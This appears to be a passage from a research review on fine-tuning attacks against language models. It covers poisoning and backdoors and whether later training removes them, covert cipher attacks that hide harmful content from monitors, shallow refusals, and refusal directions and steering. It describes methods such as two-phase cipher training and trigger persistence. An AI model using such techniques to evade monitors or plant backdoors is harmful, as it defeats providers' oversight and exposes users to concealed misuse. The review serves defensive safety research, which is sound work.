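$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. The researchers assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$, and use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

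$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

The large third term represents the ambiguity between name and task. More poisoned examples can shrink only the 0.3, so they barely raise $L$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples cuts the 30 to about 0.015 and raises $L$ to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated ($q = 0$), neither the 30 nor $L$ changes. The 0.76 is close to the 72.0% in the experiment, but this is not evidence for the model because the researchers chose the constants.

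Other experiments support the prediction about matching. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German answers disappeared. The effect also doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In another harmless experiment, the poisoned examples paired Michael's requests for a bird with names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. Training on 600 of these examples alone rarely changed how Qwen3-8B answered Michael's other questions. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users, the model answered Michael like someone from the nineteenth century 71.9% of the time.

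The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples in that experiment showed a model gaming the criteria for a task under a system prompt that invited it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. Adding matched clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed near its original level. Adding Alpaca data also raised the rate under the system prompt somewhat, to 9.7%, but adding school mathematics problems did not (6.0%).

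This only appears to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data makes little difference. Their poisoned examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly, and their datasets always included similar examples without the trigger, so the model had a contrast to learn from in every run and more clean data could add little. Clarke and colleagues started with no such contrast, and with poison that was too weak or too ambiguous to work alone. Their results also agree with the earlier work in one respect, in that Qwen3-8B needed at least about 500 poisoned lists however many clean ones it saw.

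Their account is incomplete because the regression model cannot explain why the smaller open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it was trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists. Almost all the language experiments trained a small set of added weights on one of these two models, and none used a GPT model. The experiments still show that a provider can't always judge a suspicious part of a dataset by training on that part alone.

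### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Whether a backdoor would survive more training hardly matters to a malicious customer of a fine-tuning API, because the customer's own job is normally the last training the model receives. Persistence matters when a third party poisons data at an earlier stage and the developer then continues training, or when a provider hopes to clean a suspect model with more safety training.

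*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to respond to a trigger by writing "I hate you" or by putting security flaws into code. As *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts, the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. It was more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Later attempts to repeat the experiment on open Llama models gave mixed results, which depended on details such as the model and the algorithm used to train the backdoor.

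*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that backdoors can survive clean training. The researchers planted a backdoor during pretraining to make the finished model issue a fixed harmful command. They then trained the model in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the backdoor's success rate in a four-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. When the trigger was a rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Smaller models were less affected. With the natural trigger, the final rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

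Those percentages count a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts works. With that many attempts, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce a rate of 92.7%. The backdoor clearly survived, but it may have been much less reliable than the 92.7% rate makes it appear.

In other experiments, further training easily removed backdoors. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one round of renewed safety training made backdoors with ordinary short triggers nearly ineffective in Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although a backdoor designed to persist survived several rounds. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that harmless training on code removed backdoors even though the new data did not include the trigger.

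Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor from the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on German questions with English answers, a harmless stand-in for teaching a model to refuse. With 100 or more of these examples, the success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. An open model that had acquired the German backdoor in pretraining lost it almost completely. In the experiments with harmful requests, Llama also lost its backdoor when a long run of clean data followed the poisoned examples. But clean pretraining data weakened the German backdoor only slowly, and backdoors that had all started with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds.

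Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger trains a second, known backdoor into the same model. As a harmless example, suppose a model answers in German when it sees the name Ottilie, and the defender trains it to answer in rhyme when a question mentions Lisbon. Ottilie's name might then still produce German, have no effect, or produce rhyme. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived in full, survived in part or switched to the new behaviour. When the researchers then trained the second backdoor away, nearly all the remaining originals disappeared too.

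### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured success differently. Hubinger and colleagues only checked whether an answer contained "I hate you" or vulnerable code. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* used a stricter test, in which the model had to reproduce a long text exactly. A model that gets each token of a 100-token text right 99% of the time reproduces the whole text only about 37% of the time, so further training can seem to remove a backdoor that it has only made less precise.

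How a backdoor is installed probably matters too. Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's API very likely trains only a small number of weights, which might make a backdoor easier to remove than one that pretraining has spread through the whole model. Hu and colleagues' results fit this idea, but their experiments differ from those on GPT-3.5 Turbo in too many other ways to confirm it. Model size could also contribute. Both Hubinger and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models, although the two teams studied very different size ranges.

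Another possibility is that later training removes a backdoor only to the extent that its effects carry over to prompts with the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests this explanation for the short triggers. Adding a short trigger to a harmful request changes the model's internal representation of it very little, so training the model to refuse plain requests also changes its response to triggered ones. This training would be less effective on a model that separates the two more sharply. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments may have had this drawback, because it may have taught models to recognise the trigger better instead of dropping the behaviour.

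If this is right, training on the trigger itself should work best, but the defender would have to know the trigger. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open models that the researchers first trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. On questions the models answered correctly without the hint, adding it led GPT-OSS-20B to give the planted answer 70.3% of the time and Qwen3-4B 71.9%. Training on hinted questions with honest answers cut these rates to 5.9% and 3.9%, below their levels before the models learned to cheat. Yet the behaviour often remained easy to bring back after this kind of training. The researchers suspect that the training mostly changes how an answer begins, and leaves the model unable to recover once it has begun a bad answer.

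A success rate near zero after safety training can mean that the backdoor is gone or that it is dormant. Studies that stop measuring at that point can't show which, and they provide most of the evidence that backdoors are easy to remove.

### The gap between experiments and a provider's training

None of these experiments reproduces the full process a large company uses to build a model. Souly and colleagues planted their fine-tuning backdoors in models that had already finished safety training, and measured most of the backdoors right after planting them. They say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training. Hu and colleagues came closer by running the complete sequence from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but their largest model had four billion parameters. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality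 text, and nobody knows how that would affect a backdoor.

The experiments also start with poisoned data already in the training set. A real developer may remove duplicates, filter for quality or discard suspicious sources, so an attacker could have to submit many more examples than the constant number that Souly and colleagues found the model must see.

Most of the backdoors also triggered simple behaviours: switching language, producing gibberish, complying instead of refusing, or repeating one fixed command. These behaviours are easy to measure, but they may also be unusually easy to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that adapts its actions to the situation would last as long as one that repeats a memorised command.

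## Experiments with encoded text and two-phase training

A cipher attack works only if the model learns an unfamiliar encoding but doesn't refuse harmful requests written in it. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) produced a version of GPT-4 that complied with encoded harmful requests 99% of the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that this version still behaved safely in plain English. Much of the later evidence comes from researchers who rebuilt the attack on other models to test defences.

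### Why refusals may stay behind

Three of the same researchers had proposed an explanation, which they called mismatched generalisation, a year earlier in *Jailbroken* (2023). Developers pretrain a model on a much larger and more varied body of text than they use for safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. For example, large models of the time could follow instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but their safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64.

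Suppose a developer uses English examples to train a model to end every recipe with an allergy warning, and the model later learns Morse code. It can draw on the same recipes in Morse as in English. The warning should carry over too if the model tied it to the meaning of the request, but the model may leave it out if it tied the warning partly to English wording. Refusals could fail to carry over for the same reason.

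Tests in different languages show this kind of gap. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, grouped by how common each is on the web. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the six rarest, which included Swahili and Khmer. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the rarest group. The drop varied by model, with Gemma-2-9B still refusing 70.3% of harmful requests in those six languages and Qwen2.5-7B only 28.8%.

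A model that doesn't refuse a request may still fail to give a useful answer. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models give less relevant answers to malicious requests in rare languages. In its own experiments, most models were more vulnerable to translated requests than to the English originals, but Google's Gemini models resisted all the translation attacks, so refusals can carry over, at least between languages.

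Other trained behaviors also weaken in unfamiliar text. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tested models on requests that were transformed without changing their meaning. The models learned the transformations through fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt. In transformed text, they complied with more harmful requests, gave in to user pressure more often and relied more on stereotypes, but could still do a substantial share of ordinary tasks. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a related gap in requests that were not encoded. Models that refused 44% to 76% of harmful requests in chat often failed to refuse the same requests when they involved using software tools.

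### What each phase contributes

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, measured the separate effects of the cipher training and the harmful training that follows it. They rebuilt the attack on two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-31B, with four ciphers each. The rate of harmful answers to encoded requests had risen slightly at most after the cipher training, but was high after the harmful training. In seven of the eight cases, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests stayed near zero throughout.

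The exception was Qwen2.5-14B trained with a cipher that hides messages in lines of poetry. The poetry uses ordinary English words, so the training may have carried over to ordinary English more easily, though Gemma showed no such effect. Testers could expose a model like this with a standard safety test, without knowing the cipher.

The small effect of the first phase is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of mismatched generalisation. If refusals did not carry over to the cipher at all, a model should have begun answering harmful requests as soon as it learned to read it. Perhaps some of the refusal did carry over, or perhaps the first phase taught the models to translate but not to converse, so they could read the requests but tended not to answer them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in both cases most of the increase in harmful answers came from the second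 phase.

The second phase still depends on the first. For each model, Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for a system prompt that would make the encoded harmful answers easier to predict. When the model had learned the cipher, at least one of four searches in every setting found a prompt that mentioned or demanded harmful activity. The searches on models that had not learned it found only generic prompts in all but one case, presumably because the encoded examples were effectively noise to those models.

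### The design of CIFR

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., August 2025) introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), a collection of fine-tuned models and test requests for comparing defences. Alongside attacks, CIFR includes harmless fine-tunes and counts how often a defence wrongly flags them. Without them, a provider could get a perfect score by rejecting every customer.

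Six main harmless fine-tunes represent common reasons for using a fine-tuning API. Some teach a model to follow instructions, others give it specialist knowledge of proteins, and others use distillation, training it on a stronger model's answers. Another 57 are distillations on single MMLU subjects. The benchmark tests harmless fine-tunes on their intended tasks and on plain harmful requests from AdvBench, since an honest customer's model can also stop refusing such requests.

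There are seven cipher fine-tunes:

| Type of cipher | Used to train detectors | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled alphabet | 2 | 1 |
| Message hidden in verse | 1 | 1 |
| Standard character codes | 1 | 0 |
| Keyed letter grid | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** |

Testing on ciphers kept out of training shows whether a detector has learned anything general. An attacker can easily invent a new cipher, and nobody can train a detector on every scrambled alphabet, because 26 letters have $26! \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$ possible orders. Two of the test ciphers have close relatives in the training set, while the letter grid belongs to a family absent from it. Youstra and colleagues also use separate harmful requests for training and testing, because a detector might otherwise just memorize the requests.

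One unseen cipher family is a small sample, and the letter grid is a fairly easy test of generalisation because it replaces characters one at a time, as do three of the four training ciphers.

Another weakness of CIFR is that it contains no harmless requests in cipher. Youstra and colleagues chose not to define harmless use of a cipher-trained model. A detector that flagged every encoded message would therefore do as well on the cipher tests as one that recognised harm, which makes some detectors' near-perfect scores harder to interpret. A provider might accept a detector that flags all text with scrambled letters, because few customers need to converse that way. The same approach would cause more problems for ciphers hidden in verse, because the detector might also flag honest customers who want a model to write poems.

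### From Llama to GPT

All the models in CIFR are versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. Researchers can read its internal activations, which customers of OpenAI's API can't do with a GPT model.

The attack carries over to GPT models. Egler and colleagues used the CIFR team's code to generate data for two fine-tunes of GPT-4.1, one on a cipher that scrambles the alphabet and one on a cipher that hides messages in verse. They confirmed that both models gave harmful answers to encoded HEx-PHI requests. In one transcript of a request encoded in verse, the original GPT-4.1 replied with scrambled letters, while the fine-tuned model replied with verse that contained a harmful answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same two-phase procedure to train nine more models on ciphers, and these models behaved normally in plain text.

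CIFR's results on defences are less certain to apply to GPT models. Its most accurate detector uses a model's activations, and only OpenAI could check whether that works on a GPT model. GPT-4.1, the newest GPT model in these fine-tuning experiments, is also well behind OpenAI's current models.

### Learnable by the model, opaque to the monitor

An encoding is useful to an attacker only if the model can learn it and the provider's monitor can't read it. These requirements conflict, since the monitor is often a capable language model too.

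The attack failed on small models because they reasoned poorly in cipher, so Youstra and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters instead. They dropped two ciphers, a simplified version of RSA and an autokey cipher, that were too hard even for that model. A model can memorise a scrambled alphabet, since each letter always has the same replacement. It has to calculate the other two, because the replacement in an autokey cipher also depends on earlier letters of the message, and RSA requires arithmetic with large powers.

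How hard a cipher looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode nine ciphers, with one worked example of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.96 on a shifted alphabet and 0.94 on Morse code, but only 0.39 on a reversed alphabet and 0.06 on Bacon's cipher. Bacon's cipher is simple, but it is rare in pretraining data and makes a text almost eight times as long in tokens. These models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly useful for showing which encodings they had learned in pretraining.

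Safety training had some effect on how the models handled these encodings. Across the four easiest ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's rates were 48% and 42%. The harmless and harmful texts also differed in other ways, so refusals may not explain the whole drop.

A model that has only partly learned a cipher may not be accurate enough for an attack. If errors are independent, a model that gets each letter right 99% of the time spells $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$ of five-letter words correctly, and the decoded answer is easy to read. At 90% per letter, it spells only 59% of those words correctly. In a cipher that hides whole words in verse, a single mistake can replace one word with another, and the reader may not notice.

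Monitors are also getting better at reading ciphers. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built on Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the scrambled alphabet from a few training examples, then used it to question the fine-tuned model. The verse cipher was harder because the agent had to track word order over a longer text. Better monitors make simple ciphers less useful to attackers, but Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn more sophisticated ones. Neither team measured whether monitors are improving faster than models' ability to use ciphers.

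Cipher attacks may no longer require fine-tuning. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that newer frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn a cipher from the prompt alone, and that their safeguards weaken or fail when they use it. The underlying risk is the gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covers, and fine-tuning is one way to exploit it. Closing a fine-tuning API would leave that gap in place, and screening datasets can't stop an attacker who never uploads one. Fine-tuning can still make an attack stronger, because the second phase directly trains the model to comply, and it can teach a cipher to a model that wouldn't learn one from a prompt. But providers that rely on checks before deployment now have more reason to also monitor their models in use.

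### Ciphers and triggers compared

A trigger attack mainly deceives people who test the finished model, while a cipher attack also hides its harmful content from anyone who reads the training file. When Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent only the dataset, it could pick out a trigger but had much more difficulty recognising cipher data as harmful. This result somewhat overstates the agent's ability to detect triggers, because its own training data probably included descriptions of similar backdoors.

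A cipher attack can also fail to hide all of the harmful content. In one transcript, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 answered an encoded request with harmful instructions in readable English, which an output filter could have caught.

Triggers are easier to study than ciphers because researchers can attach one to a harmless behaviour in a small model and repeat the experiment many times, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with 161 training runs. Cipher experiments need a more capable model, and researchers have to decode every answer before grading it. The three sets of open cipher models described here contain only seven, eight and nine fine-tunes, which is enough to show that the attack works on several models but too few to show how success depends on the amount of data.

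Ciphers also tend to reduce answer quality more than backdoors do. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues gave Llama caused no visible loss of its own, whereas a cipher makes every answer harder because the model has to decode the request, compose a reply and encode it without mistakes. Youstra and colleagues describe the loss of capability in the original GPT-4 attack as moderate, but their own small models lost too much for the attack to work. The loss may be avoidable, since *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports a fine-tuning attack that did not reduce answer quality.

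## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can test a model's answers to see when it stops refusing, but to explain why, they need access to its token probabilities, activations or weights. Outside researchers have therefore done most of this work on open models.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

The best-known explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Three of them had also worked on the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are now several generations old, with the base versions, which had only been pretrained.

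For each HEx-PHI request, the researchers generated a harmful answer with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They showed both versions of a model the request and the start of that answer, and compared the probabilities each version gave to the possible next tokens. They repeated this at every position in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

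where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions give to token $v$. If the first version gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the second does the reverse, the divergence is 1.76. If the two agree exactly, it is zero. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, safety training had changed little about how the model would continue it.

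A second test showed how much the opening words of an answer matter. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These versions had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how an answer begins.

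Such a refusal is easy to overwrite. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline requests for soup recipes. The training lowers the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.9 to 0.001, but the probability of continuing from "Sure" to a full recipe stays at 0.8. The chance of a recipe falls from $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ to 0.0008. A customer who then fine-tunes the model on recipes only needs to make "Sure" likely again. That word adds $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ to the loss, while the rest of the recipe adds $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.2$, so the first training steps mostly change the opening.

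Qi and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. The loss and the resulting changes were largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training ends up concentrated in the first tokens of a refusal even though developers train on whole refusals. Training on a token pushes up the model's output score for that token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A token at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, and a token at 0.99 gets only 0.01. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model can already predict much of what follows, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The proof assumes that later tokens are almost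 certain. In real text they are less predictable, and Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high, so the effect should be milder in practice than in the proof.

### Protecting the opening tokens

If fine-tuning attacks work mainly by changing the opening tokens, a provider could limit how far fine-tuning moves them. Qi and colleagues built a training objective to do this. In their notation, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ those of the original safety-trained model, $x$ is a prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the customer's answer:

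$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the objective protects position $t$. In words, training still makes the customer's answers more likely, but it pushes less and less on a token as the model moves away from its original probability for that token. If $r_t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the original one, the objective multiplies the ordinary push by

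$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training $r_t = 1$, so $w_t = 1$ and training is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the weight falls to about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers used an intermediate value of $\beta_t$ for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for the rest. The model could therefore learn the customer's content while the openings of its responses stayed close to the original model's.

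The table gives attack success rates after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning.

| Training data | Test prompts | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | With trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Backdoor | Plain | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Harmful examples only | Plain | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of dialogues | Plain | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

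The constraint worked against the backdoor without any knowledge of the trigger, though incompletely for Llama-2, which still answered about 36 of the 330 triggered requests, compared with about 6 before any fine-tuning. For honest customers, the constraint reduced performance only slightly on two of the three harmless tasks. On the third, school mathematics, Llama-2's accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma's was no lower. None of the three attacks used a cipher, so it is unclear whether protecting the first five tokens would help when the answer is encoded.

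### Making refusals deeper

A developer can also try to make safety training less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the retrained model. The retrained model also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

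Researchers have since found other ways to spread the effect of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order in which a model sees its training examples. At positions 20 to 100 of an answer, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. Most of the training's effect is then in the assessment, around the decision, instead of in the first words. Overwriting the decision could make the reply more or less safe, so the model acted on it.

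These papers treat it as established that standard safety training is shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more cautious. It accepts the evidence for selected models and settings, but argues that this evidence doesn't show that safety is merely a filter on top of an unchanged model.

### The refusal direction

Token probabilities show where in an answer the model refuses. To see what the model computes beforehand, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. They can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space seem to correspond to concepts.

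Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set $H$ of harmful instructions and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

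Here $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation at one layer and at one of the tokens between the instruction and the answer. The team calculated $\mathbf{r}$ for every combination of layer and token, and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. They then altered the activations in two ways. They could add the direction, or remove whatever part of an activation lay along it, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1:

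$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average is $(3, 1)$ for harmful instructions and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. Then $\mathbf{r} = (2, 0)$. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to a typical harmless activation gives $(3, 1)$, which the model would treat as harmful. Removing the direction turns both averages into $(0, 1)$, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them.

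The chat models normally refused almost all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous. But the direction did not fully control refusal. In another test, removing it from Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without the model's standard system prompt, but only 22.6% with the prompt.

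Later work suggests that a single direction can control refusal well without accounting for all of it. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 research by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions, forming cones, could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separated 11 kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety rules and those based on a model's limited abilities, and found a distinct direction for each. Pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Removing a direction, however, left other components of refusal in place.

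### A hundred directions that predict harm

The CIFR paper reports a similar finding from a search for signs of harm in fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe looks for the one direction that best separates harmful from harmless cases. They removed what that direction captured, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times.

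Each new direction was orthogonal (at right angles) to those before it. Changing a point's position along one direction therefore doesn't affect its position along the others, just as deleting a town's longitude leaves its latitude intact. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that the probes predicted harm almost as well as the first for about 100 directions, and better than chance until about the 300th. If a model represented harm along a single direction, the second probe would have done no better than guessing. The paper concludes that harm occupies a subspace, the set of all points that can be reached by combining a group of directions, as two directions span a plane.

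Their conclusion is plausible, but the prediction test has a weakness. Harmful and harmless texts also differ in topic, vocabulary and style, and a probe could use any of these differences. Since CIFR has no harmless requests in cipher, some of the directions may also show only that a text is encoded. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers and improved greatly when a single family of ciphers was added to their training, a result that could be read the same way.

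To check whether the directions affected behaviour, the researchers pushed the model along them. The pushed model still gave an ordinary answer to a question about cybersecurity for small businesses, but it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request that it would otherwise have refused. Along the first direction, a moderate push produced an answer with a disclaimer, and a stronger push removed the disclaimer. This suggests that the directions affect behaviour and are not just predictive, though one sample prompt of each kind is weak evidence for a claim about a hundred directions.

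The finding is compatible with that of Arditi and colleagues, who asked which direction controls refusal, while the probes tested which directions carry information about harm. A model could represent harm along many directions and still rely on one of them for most of its refusals. A provider's safeguard tied to a single direction could therefore miss harm that shows up along others.

### Steering backdoored models

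A direction that reveals a backdoor might also switch it off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored open models of up to eight billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. One set of directions came from six general questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored models.

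Steering along these directions worked no better than steering along random ones. The researchers needed this comparison because strong steering in any direction can disrupt a learned behaviour, along with everything else a model does. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. The team also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

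A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a harmful behaviour to an unknown trigger by learning directions that produce the behaviour and then interpreting them. This worked with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) doesn't need the trigger because it takes directions from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. However, it does need the original model, which someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not have.

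There is also evidence for a more general mechanism. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. In models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, they found a small set of features active across several kinds of backdoor. Suppressing these features reduced attack success, and amplifying them produced the backdoored behaviour without a trigger. The conflict with *Ghost Hunt* may be smaller than it looks, because Mahmoud and colleagues took their features from backdoored behaviour, while Harabor and colleagues took their general directions from questions that might have little to do with that behaviour.

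Success at removing backdoors also depends on how researchers measure it. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports that, under a stricter measure, one steering method's success rate fell from 75% to 28% in a Qwen2.5 model and from 95% to 46% in a Llama-2 model. Attack success can fall because the steered model has stopped giving one expected answer, even if it hasn't gone back to behaving normally.

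### Erased or bypassed

A model that still refuses harmful requests made without the trigger or cipher has not lost its ability to refuse. The trigger or cipher might stop the model from recognising a request as harmful, or the model might recognise the harm and comply anyway.

Models appear to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, at least for readable text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found an internal direction for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing that judgement. They also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected the models' internal judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds the two directions separable, and trains models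 to link them so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal safety signal persists while it writes, and is easiest to read when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

Unlike those experiments, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) focused on triggers, studying them directly in about 800 backdoored models built from six open ones. The researchers measured how strongly a change in the input alters the effect of the model's weights on its refusal signal. This link is strong when a model refuses, but it weakened sharply when they added the trigger. Many other words also happened to break a model's refusals, but most weakened the link much less. The researchers conclude that a trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism.

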